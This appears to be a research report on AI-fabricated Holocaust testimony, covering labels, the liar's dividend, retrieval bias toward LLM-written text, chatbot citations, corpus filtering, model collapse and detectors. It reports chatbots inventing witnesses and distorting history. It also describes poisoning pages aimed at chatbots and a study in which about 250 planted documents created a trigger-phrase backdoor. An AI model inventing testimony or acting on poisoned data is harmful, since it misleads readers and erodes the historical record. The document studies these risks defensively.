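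People can also come to "remember" public events that never took place. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) presented 443 people with fabricated political scandals, and some later recalled them as real. Homemade deepfakes produced these false memories, but not consistently better than simple text did. This is closer to the case of an invented massacre or camp orchestra, though a modern politician is a more familiar subject.

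### Doubting true accounts

A reader who cannot tell real accounts from invented ones can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of another. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts are fake and she believes 90% of what she reads. She will believe 90 fakes and doubt 90 genuine accounts. If warnings about AI persuade her to believe only half, she will believe 50 fakes and doubt 450 genuine accounts.

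Warnings seem to have this effect. In *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of 897 Canadian adults, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues found that information about generative AI made news less believable to the participants who received it. Knowing that fakes are mixed in with real texts may matter as much as any single warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in the host only if readers believed that the set contained both human-written and AI-written profiles. Readers of Holocaust testimony now have reason to believe that much of what they see online is a similar mix.

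People who want to deny the truth can exploit such suspicion. As the public learns that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more plausibly call genuine evidence fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a true report of an embarrassing remark by one of four politicians. Some then saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the report as fake. One version stressed that nobody knows what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

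The tactic worked against written reports. The statement about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the one about opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent, and even supporters of the other party became less opposed.

Calling a video report fake brought no gain in three of four tests. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, just after an election. The evidence that people stopped believing the reports is also mixed. Only the final experiment, which asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, found a clear drop in belief, from 44 percent to about 35 percent. Calling a report fake did not lower trust in the media compared with staying silent. It also did not clearly outperform a plain denial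 that made no mention of fakes, so part of the dividend may come simply from lying.

None of the experiments involved historical testimony. If the results carry over, someone who wants to discredit survivors will have more success with written statements than with filmed interviews like those in the Fortunoff archive. Filmed interviews may be losing that protection, though. The last video test took place before ordinary users could generate realistic videos, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22 to 8 percent over the two years of experiments.

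### What a label changes

An "AI-generated" label describes how a post was made, but readers also take it as a hint about whether the post is true. In a study of 4,976 British and American participants, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true and even when a person had written them. It lowered perceived accuracy about a third as much as the label "false" did. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), with over 1,300 participants in the United States and Europe, also found that labels on AI images lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones.

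Other results conflict with these. *It Works When It Works* found that labels told people where political images came from without changing how true the images seemed. In an experiment with more than 400 people, reported by The Debrief, AI labels made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible. The wording of labels matters too. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels about how a post was made with labels about its potential to mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but simply stating that a post was AI-generated did little to discourage people from engaging with it, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026).

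A reader may believe a label saying that a text is AI-generated and still be persuaded by the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans arguments about public policies that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The messages shifted views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no difference, although most participants believed it, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that deepfake videos also influenced viewers despite warnings.

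Labels should matter more for testimony than for arguments, because an argument about college sports is equally good whoever wrote it, while a memory that nobody had is weak evidence. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) offers some support for this. Participants read stories about parents' experiences, and learning that an AI had written them often made the stories feel less genuine. "I thought they were real people not made up stories", one said. Others still found the stories useful as examples. These comments come from a small part of a study about something else, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with accounts of an atrocity.

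Labels can also affect unlabelled posts, because readers may assume that a post without a label is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI images. For some participants, three of the six AI images had labels. Labelled images lost about 0.27 standard deviations of perceived authenticity, and unlabelled images gained about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same kind of gain with 11,044 participants, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of it.

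With these figures one can estimate how many fakes a platform must label before labels do more good than harm. If *p* is the share of fakes with a label, the loss and the gain cancel out when:

p × 0.27 = (1 − p) × 0.054

This gives *p* = 1/6, or about 17 percent. Facebook had labelled 16 percent of the AI videos in the Neuengamme memorial's sample, so its video labels may have barely changed overall belief in the fakes. The estimate is rough, because Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled half of the fakes, and people who rarely see a label may infer less from its absence. The calculation also ignores that when people believe unlabelled pictures more, they believe genuine photographs more too.

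### Crowding out

The evidence on crowding out mainly shows how much attention AI-made history can attract. Brolich and Neovesky (2026), in *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception*, collected data on 5,565 English-language "POV" history videos posted on TikTok between January and September 2025. Together the videos had 765 million views, but half had 876 or fewer, and one video accounted for almost 9 percent of the total.

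View counts do not show what people would have watched instead. If they would have watched a cooking video, the fabricated testimony did not draw them away from a survivor's account. Makers of the videos say that the clips arouse curiosity and lead people to do their own research, which might even increase the audience for genuine accounts. Nobody has tested either effect. Genuine history can compete on TikTok, where Susanne Siegert's criticism of the Auschwitz clips had three times as many views as the most popular clip.

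Brolich and Neovesky also compared 1,000 comments on Holocaust videos with 1,000 on Black Death videos and found disproportionately more hate speech and disinformation under the Holocaust videos. Viewers may therefore encounter denial below an invented scene. However, the study did not compare AI-made videos with genuine ones, and a real survivor's interview might attract the same comments.

### Testing what readers know a year later

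No study appears to have measured whether months of exposure to fabricated testimony change what people know about a historical event. The follow-ups described here lasted about a week. In Soto-Sanfiel and Fu's experiment, belief in the scientists' accounts declined over that time, and PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which the damage to politicians' reputations had largely faded after the same interval. But those participants saw the material in an isolated experiment, whereas social media users may see new posts about the camps every day.

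A longer experiment could use a small, well-documented camp that few people have heard of, so that everyone starts with about the same knowledge. Participants would read two short accounts a week for three months in an imitation of a social media feed. Researchers would assign them at random to five groups:

- genuine testimony only
- synthetic testimony without labels
- the same synthetic testimony with labels
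- a mixture of genuine and unlabelled synthetic testimony
- posts about an unrelated subject

Half of the synthetic accounts would be accurate. The others would contain planted errors, such as a wrong month for the camp's evacuation or an orchestra that never existed. This would separate the effect of false details from that of an invented narrator. The researchers would test everyone after a day, a month, six months and a year, counting how many true facts each person knew and how many planted errors each accepted. To measure doubt, they would show all five groups the same genuine interview at the end and ask how far they believed it. Crowding out would mean that people who read the mixture knew fewer true facts than people who read only genuine testimony for the same amount of time.

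The experiment would need to be large but not impossibly so. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

Five groups would require 1,960 people at the final test. If half dropped out over the year, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,900, far fewer than Schiff and colleagues recruited. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people.

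The harder problem is ethical, since some participants would believe false things about a real atrocity for a year. Unlike the Zurich team, the researchers could ask for consent in advance and warn participants that some material might be deceptive, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues did. They could restrict the errors to dates and buildings, leave out anything a denier could use, and correct the errors after the last test. A follow-up to *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after such a correction, but those participants had not spent three months with the false material. The researchers would therefore have to test people again some weeks after the correction, and repeat it if their answers still included the orchestra.

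## Tracing how invented witnesses reach search results and chatbot answers

People who never saw a fabricated testimony on Facebook may still come across its invented witness in a search result or a chatbot's answer. Nobody seems to have traced one such testimony all the way from post to search result or chatbot answer, but researchers have tested several of the steps separately. In a hypothetical case, a page owner has a model write the memories of "Marta", an invented survivor of a small labour camp that only a few genuine documents mention.

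### From a post to a search index

The page owner posts Marta's story with a generated portrait. Facebook could remove the post or label it, but it had labelled only about a third of the posts that Possin collected for the Neuengamme memorial. Any label is also attached to the post, so it is lost when a reader copies the text into a blog about local history. The blogger could stop the story from spreading further by asking who Marta was and where she gave her account. If he introduces her as "a survivor" instead, the next person has less reason to ask. Other sites may republish the blog post, and some may have a model reword it, which makes the copies look like separate sources.

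A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, then finds the blog. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but someone whose income depends on visitors has no reason to. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites carrying misinformation do. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that websites blocking Google's AI crawler were significantly less likely to appear in AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's results. A memorial that blocks AI crawlers to protect survivors' testimony may therefore leave Marta's story with less competition.

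Next, the search engine adds the page to its index, the database that it searches in place of the live web. A company could filter out synthetic pages at this point. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) suggests flagging pages that are very fluent but name few sources. That might catch Marta, but it would also catch many genuine memoirs, since survivors rarely cite sources for their own memories. A company could also use an AI detector. Pangram, the detector that Allaham and Diakopoulos chose, made no mistakes on a set of 200 human texts but missed 31 percent of 105 recent articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. A detector also cannot distinguish an invented witness from a real survivor who used AI to help write her story.

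### Does ranking favour AI-written text?

When somebody searches for the camp, the search engine has to put the indexed pages in order. Keyword systems such as BM25 look for the words of the query in each page and give rare words more weight. Neural retrievers turn the query *q* and the page *d* into two lists of numbers, h(q) and h(d), and multiply them together to get a score:

s(q, d) = h(q) · h(d)

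The score is high when the model places the two close together in meaning, even if they share few words. Many systems then pass the best candidates to a slower model, called a re-ranker, which reorders them.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether these systems treat human and AI text alike. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts without changing the meaning, mixed the rewrites with the originals and ran 300 queries. The table shows how often each system ranked the original version of the right abstract first, and how often it ranked the rewritten version first. The last column is the difference between these two rates (original minus rewritten) divided by their average, so a negative number means that the AI version did better.

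| System | Human original first | AI rewrite first | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 26.7% | 21.0% | +23.9% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% | −25.5% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% | −45.3% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% | −47.0% |
| monoT5 (re-ranker) | 19.7% | 39.7% | −67.3% |

People who compared a sample of the pairs found both versions equally relevant, so the neural systems were apparently responding to style. Dai and colleagues called this effect source bias.

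Later tests traced much of retrievers' bias toward LLM-generated text to their training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result, then tested Contriever before it had been trained on queries paired with relevant passages. On the same abstracts, this earlier version ranked the human originals first more often (+19.9%). After training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and passages, it favored the LLM-generated versions (−25.5%). Other retrievers at that early stage favored human or LLM-generated text depending on the dataset.

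Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and found the same pattern. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels ranked AI text higher in almost every test, while five general-purpose models gave mixed results. The size of the problem therefore depends on which retriever a company uses, which companies seldom disclose.

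Researchers disagree about what the retrievers learn from this training. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words a language model can easily predict. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are, like AI text, more predictable than the rest, so a retriever could learn to reward predictability. But the correlation between perplexity and a page's score was only −0.02 to −0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations and found that it matched relevance barely better than chance, so predictability alone probably explains little.

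Developers can reduce the bias without settling that question. Huang and colleagues did so by training on irrelevant passages that were as polished as the relevant ones, and by removing the part of each page's numbers associated with polish.

Keyword systems are not a complete safeguard. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that they rank AI-written documents higher when an AI has rephrased the query, which chatbots often do before searching.

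All these experiments compared texts with the same content, and none used testimony. Real search engines also rank pages by more than their wording. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that ordinary Google search was significantly more likely than Google's generative tools to return popular websites and those of government or educational institutions. This should help a large memorial outrank Marta's blog. But Makhortykh (2026), in *The Mnemonic Paradox*, warns that search algorithms do not necessarily put heritage institutions first, and that these institutions' competitors often know more about search optimisation.

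### From the ranking to the answer

If a chatbot retrieves the blog, its answer may read, "One survivor, Marta, recalled that prisoners slept two to a plank." The answer may link to the blog, but nothing on the blog shows that a model wrote the story.

Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often chatbots cite AI-written pages. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram. About 16 percent appeared to be AI-written:

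| Chatbot | Cited pages classified as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The real share is probably higher, because the detector misses some AI text. If it missed 31 percent of AI text here too and never mistook human text for AI text, the overall figure would be about 23 percent. Of the AI-written pages, 97 percent came from outside the 25 most-cited websites. Marta's story would most likely appear on one of these minor sites. However, the questions were not about history, and an AI-written page can be accurate.

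The chatbot's developer could still keep Marta's account from passing as real testimony by having the answer state that it comes from an unsourced blog. The developer could also tell the model who wrote each page before it answers. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that authorship information changed how well models attributed their answers to sources by 3 to 18 percent, and that models can favour pages explicitly labelled as written by humans. This information helps if it is true, but Marta's page names a survivor as its author, so the same bias could make the model more likely to cite it.

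Readers may not check the sources behind an AI answer. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany, 18.6 percent of American and 12.7 percent of German respondents said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. Makhortykh, who conducted the survey with Victoria Vziatysheva, points out that chatbot users have no need to open the links, because the answer already contains what they asked for. The same applies to Google users who read only the AI Overview. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that an Overview appeared above the ordinary results for 51.5 percent of typical queries.

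### Why obscure events are most exposed

Many thousands of genuine pages about Auschwitz would far outnumber twenty fabricated ones. But if a small camp has only ten genuine pages, twenty fabricated ones would make up two thirds of the pages about it.

Yu and colleagues happened to simulate these proportions. For each of 1,000 general questions, they collected ten web pages through Google and added AI-written pages one at a time. A cheap model wrote them by combining the real pages, with instructions to act as a specialist in search optimisation. The AI pages took more of the top ten places than their numbers would suggest:

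| AI pages added to ten real ones | Share of all pages | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, AI ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 80% |

Meanwhile, the accuracy of the final answers stayed between 68 and 71 percent. The AI pages were correct 67 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the real pages, because the model had merged several sources. A company that monitored only accuracy would have noticed nothing. This is a serious gap for historians, since every fact about Marta's camp could be right even though invented people had displaced the real witnesses.

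In a second test, Yu and colleagues added pages in which a model had replaced names and numbers with false ones. These pages made up as much as 24 percent of the top ten results under BM25. The AI ranker kept nearly all of them out, and the model that wrote the answers almost never cited them. These results are encouraging for ordinary questions, which many reliable sources cover. But when the question is about a little-known camp, a model may have nothing in its training data or the other search results that contradicts Marta's account.

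Genuine accounts of obscure places may also be harder to find because of how they are written. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) examines whether neural retrievers favour some documents regardless of the query. In a small demonstration, the researchers put the meaningless marker "[X]" in front of 90 percent of the relevant documents in a training set. Retrievers trained on that set had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the marker.

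Real training data contain subtler markers. People who build these collections tend to mark comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics as relevant, and often leave niche or fragmentary texts unjudged. Valentini and colleagues matched otherwise similar Wikipedia paragraphs and found that neural retrievers located the favoured kind much more easily. The gap was considerably smaller with BM25.

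Testimony is often fragmentary. An interview may run for hours, return to the same event twice and never name the camp, whereas a model can produce Marta's whole story in 400 tidy words. An archive could reduce this disadvantage by placing a short summary above each transcript, with the witness's name, the place and the dates, and by publishing a page for every small site on which it holds records. In 2023, Makhortykh and colleagues suggested that AI-generated content could populate digital memorials where material is lacking. Even with good intentions, this would be risky, because copies could spread as Marta's story did.

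### False pages meant for chatbots

Someone may also publish false pages mainly to influence chatbots, whether or not people visit them. Allaham and Diakopoulos note that companies already use a version of this tactic by posting AI-written lists of the "best" products with their own at the top.

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots often repeated the network's false claims. Some observers concluded that its operators were "grooming" language models by flooding the web. Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and Sydorova argued instead in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that chatbots refer to Kremlin disinformation because of gaps in the available information, not because of manipulation.

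Both explanations can be partly right, since a planted page has most influence where there is little else to find. Chatbot companies can block the network's websites if planting is the main problem. But if the main problem is a lack of reliable pages, new sites can take their place, and somebody has to publish reliable pages on the neglected subjects. This dispute concerned current politics, and nobody appears to have documented a similar campaign built on invented historical witnesses.

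### Witnesses that no page contains

Chatbots can also invent witnesses whom no web page mentions. These look the same to a reader as witnesses retrieved from the web, but the problem needs a different solution. If a chatbot found Marta on a blog, the reader can find the blog too, and the search company can remove it from the index. There is nothing to remove if the model made her up, and the same question in a new conversation may produce a different name. A developer can make this less likely by having the model quote only from documents it has retrieved, or decline to answer when it finds none. But once a user posts an invented quotation online, it can spread like any other quotation.

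The clearest evidence comes from *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026), which tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard in September 2023 with 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Some of the 666 responses quoted testimonies or witnesses that did not exist, although no question had asked for any. Bard added false claims of some kind in more than half of its responses, most often in Ukrainian. The study does not count invented witnesses separately.

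Even the best combinations of chatbot and language gave accurate responses only about half the time. They usually did well on the massacre at Babyn Yar, where German forces killed about 33,000 Jews in September 1941, and worse on the Lviv pogrom and the massacre in Lyubar. This again suggests that little-known events carry the greatest risk. Because the researchers asked each question only once per chatbot and language, some differences could be due to chance.

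The UN cultural agency UNESCO published *AI and the Holocaust: Rewriting history?* in June 2024. The Times of Israel quotes the report's warning about "the introduction of falsehoods or dissemination of biased information" and the gradual loss of public trust in authentic records. Developers have since replaced the chatbots in use then. No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2023 test on current models, so how often they still invent witnesses is unknown.

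### Asking for a false version of history

A newer benchmark, *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), covers historical distortion more broadly, using 500 contested events of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries from 45 countries and regions. The researchers paired a factual account of each event with a documented revisionist one promoted by a government or political movement. They then wrote 5,500 neutral prompts, covering each event in 11 situations such as a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a commemorative speech. A second set of prompts asked openly for the revisionist version.

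Five mid-sized models, all older and weaker than today's best, generated the responses. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether each response was closer to the factual account. The table shows the share of responses that failed.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
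| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.6% | 96.9% |

With neutral prompts, the models seldom presented the revisionist account as true. Even Mistral's model did so in only a little over 1 percent of all its responses. More often, the models treated both accounts as equally valid, or they left out or softened the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Social media posts and museum labels were among the least reliable formats, and fact checks and textbook chapters were among the most reliable.

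In one case, a prompt asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957 but did not name it. The accident was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded. The model instead invented a dam burst that killed hundreds of people, and gave a date and the name of a river.

The high failure rates in the last column mostly measure how often models did what the prompt asked. A model that writes a denialist speech on request has not necessarily misled the user, who may be preparing a lesson on propaganda. But some prompts contained a false premise, such as a request to defend a country against "false accusations" about something it had done. A user who believed that premise would have received further support for it.

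The scores are approximate because no professional historian took part and the AI judges sometimes disagreed. On a sample of 30 responses, the judges' majority verdict matched that of five human raters 86 percent of the time. None of the 11 situations called for first-person testimony, so the benchmark does not show whether a model distorts events more readily in a survivor's voice than in a speech or a museum label.

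## Keeping fabricated accounts out of training corpora

The crawler that finds the blog with Marta's story may also be collecting text to train language models. A search company can later delete the blog from its index, but a developer has no simple way to remove one story from a model already trained on it. It is therefore best to remove fabricated accounts before training. The usual filters are poorly suited to this because developers built them to remove badly written pages, and Marta's story is well written.

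### How a developer builds a corpus

Many developers start their training corpora with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has saved copies of public web pages since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.74 billion captured pages per crawl since 2019, of which only 58 percent had at least 500 characters of main text.

Developers first apply simple rules that take little computing power. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes that most web datasets have already gone through such rules, which catch blank pages and crude machine-made spam. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes how C4, an influential corpus from 2020, was also filtered to remove pages that were not in English and pages that contained "bad words". The list had about 400 such words. These filters would keep Marta's story, which is in correct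 English and contains no obscenities, but they may remove a real survivor's account because it repeats what a guard shouted at her.

The next step removes duplicates. C4's makers looked for matching passages three lines long. If twenty websites copy Marta's story word for word, the corpus keeps one copy, but it keeps all twenty if the site owners had a model reword the story so that no three lines match. A genuine interview is reduced to one copy when a museum, a library and an archive all publish the same text. Removing duplicates can therefore increase the share of fabricated testimony in a corpus relative to genuine testimony.

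Developers then score pages for quality, often with a small model trained on examples of good text, or by asking a large language model for a rating. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) says there is no universal standard for "high-quality" text. Its own definition begins with "human-written", but a model given only a page's text cannot check whether a person wrote it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar collection favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. A transcript full of half-finished sentences and an interviewer's questions is likely to score below Marta's tidy paragraphs.

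*Recycling the Web* uses a language model to write an improved version of each document discarded for a low score, so that it can be reconsidered for training. If the document is a survivor's transcript, the new version may keep the facts, but it is no longer in her own words.

Finally, the developer decides how much of the corpus should come from websites, books, computer code and other sources. Giving books more weight than blogs makes Marta's post less influential, but it would give more influence to a fabricated memoir sold as an e-book under her name. None of the steps includes a check on whether Marta existed, and the corpus can be far too large for any staff to read. The developers of Llama 3 trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

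### How much of the web AI has written

All estimates of the AI-written share of the web come from running samples of pages through AI detectors. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They corrected their results for AI text the detectors missed and for false positives, which they measured on pages saved before 2022, when almost nobody published AI text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), reports the uncorrected share that one detector flagged in samples of 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used newly published pages from the Internet Archive and judged each by its longest paragraph.

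Two estimates come from marketing companies. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* describes running three detectors on 55,400 articles. In a message to a web standards mailing list, Gandon (2026) cites an Ahrefs count of 900,000 new pages.

| Estimate | Pages counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
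| Visokay and colleagues | English only, old and new | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Ahrefs, cited by Gandon | New pages with any AI text | April 2025 | 74% |

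Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Ahrefs counted any page with some AI text, but classified only 2.5 percent of pages as purely AI-written. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, note that researchers do not consistently define what they are trying to detect. Older human-written pages also lower AI's overall share, but they make up less of the total as new articles are added, about half of them AI-written. This explains why Graphite can find that AI's share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025 while Visokay and colleagues find its share of all pages rising faster than before, by 8.1 percentage points a year.

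The gap between 33 and 10 percent for English pages is harder to explain. Both teams sampled Common Crawl within about a month of each other, and both used the same open detector from the company Pangram. Visokay and colleagues estimated that it catches about 72.5 percent of fully AI-written English text, and the Pew team found that it wrongly flagged about 1 percent of old pages. Correcting Pew's figure with these two numbers gives:

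(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.725 − 0.01) ≈ 0.13

That is still far below 33 percent. The teams set different thresholds for calling a page AI-written, and Visokay and colleagues excluded very short pages, but nobody has shown how much each choice affects the estimates. A developer cannot tell from the published figures whether a tenth or a third of the English web is AI-written.

The studies agree more about where AI text is common. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5 percent of .com pages, compared with about 6 percent of .edu and .gov pages. It was also more common on websites that few others link to (27.5 percent) than on the most central ones (11.6 percent). Marta's blog would be among the sites with few incoming links.

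None of the studies counted memoirs or testimonies separately. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the spread of AI text and the rate of false statements, but they found that AI-written pages were more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Invented camp stories with kind prisoners and grateful survivors, like many that Possin collected for the Neuengamme memorial, would fit this pattern.

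### What happens when models train on model output

AI text is an imperfect copy of human writing, so errors can accumulate when each model trains on the output of the one before it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The models first lose rare content, and later their output becomes uniform and bears little resemblance to the original data.

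Rare content can disappear even if each model copies its training data perfectly, because every new corpus is a finite sample. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain camp, and a model writes a million documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the camp is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

If a camp is missing from the generated text used to train the next model, that model will contain no information about it, and no later model can recover that information from the generated text. If Auschwitz appears in one document in a thousand, it has practically no chance of being lost this way.

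Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect by training a small language model on Wikipedia articles, having it write a replacement for the entire dataset, and training the next model on that replacement. The models got worse over successive generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model continued by describing something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When the team kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

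Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers do not normally throw away their old data. They trained a series of small models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, errors increased. When the output was added to everything collected before, errors stayed level or fell. The team also proved a similar result for a much simpler kind of model. If *c* is the error from fitting the first model, the error after *n* rounds is:

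Replacing the data: c × n

Adding to the data: at most c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65c

After ten rounds, replacement gives an error of 10c, while accumulation gives at most 1.55c. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the growing corpus, so its errors matter less.

The experiments have limits. The largest language model had 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. In a test with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the damage but did not stop it. The models still varied major features such as gender, but seemed to stop producing less common details such as glasses. This is a concern for historians because a small camp is more like one of those less common details than a major feature.

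Later research has not settled the argument. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse follows when synthetic data fully replace real data, but concludes that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. These results are compatible, since a model can stop improving without getting worse in each generation. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), which reviews findings on both sides, suggests that developers may need fresh real data in every round to be safe in the long run. Dolezal and colleagues add that nobody knows whether the effects are the same when a corpus mixes the output of many models, as the web does.

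A developer who keeps a large store of older English text therefore has little reason to fear that a model will start producing nonsense. The loss of rare facts is more plausible and harder to notice. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), collapsing language models can remain fluent while they become less accurate about facts.

### Rare testimonies and small languages

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that collapse will affect small languages and marginalised communities first, because a modest amount of AI text can outweigh the little genuine text they have. They also apply a theoretical model in which cutting an AI model's error to a tenth takes ten times as much text if the data is clean, and a hundred times as much if 10 percent of it is synthetic. An English-language developer may be able to find that much text, but a community whose last witnesses have died cannot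 record more testimony.

According to Jarvis and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity might train trillions of models before noticing model collapse. Jarvis and colleagues respond that this argument assumes abundant real data, which many languages lack.

So far, AI text is less common outside English. Visokay and colleagues found it on 17 percent of pages with no English, about half the English rate. But this figure combines all other languages, so the share in a language such as Yiddish or Romani could be much higher. Their detector also caught only 36 percent of the AI text in a multilingual test.

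Keeping all the original data also does not preserve its share of the corpus. Suppose there are ten genuine pages about Marta's camp, and each generation of models adds ten synthetic ones. After nine rounds, the genuine pages make up only 10 percent of the total. The corpus may show no sign of collapse even though most of its pages about the camp are invented. The synthetic pages may also contain new errors, since a page owner who wants a touching story has no reason to stay close to the genuine accounts.

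In October 2025, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could make models of different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They did not test whether so few documents could change a model's answers about history.

### What a detector removes

The obvious remedy is to run an AI detector over the corpus. Suppose it contains 1,000,000 accounts, of which 50,000 are synthetic, and that a detector catches 95 percent of the synthetic accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine ones:

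Fakes removed: 50,000 × 0.95 = 47,500

Fakes missed: 50,000 − 47,500 = 2,500

Genuine accounts discarded: 950,000 × 0.01 = 9,500

The synthetic share falls from 5 percent to under 0.3 percent, but one in six of the discarded accounts came from a real witness.

These error rates are realistic for polished English. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages by established authors. Two detectors flagged none of these passages as AI-generated, and the third flagged 4 percent. The detectors caught almost all AI text written from a short instruction, but missed 10 to 18 percent of passages in which a model imitated a particular author's style. A careful forger would therefore evade detection more often than the example assumes. If the detector missed 18 percent, 9,000 fakes would stay in the corpus.

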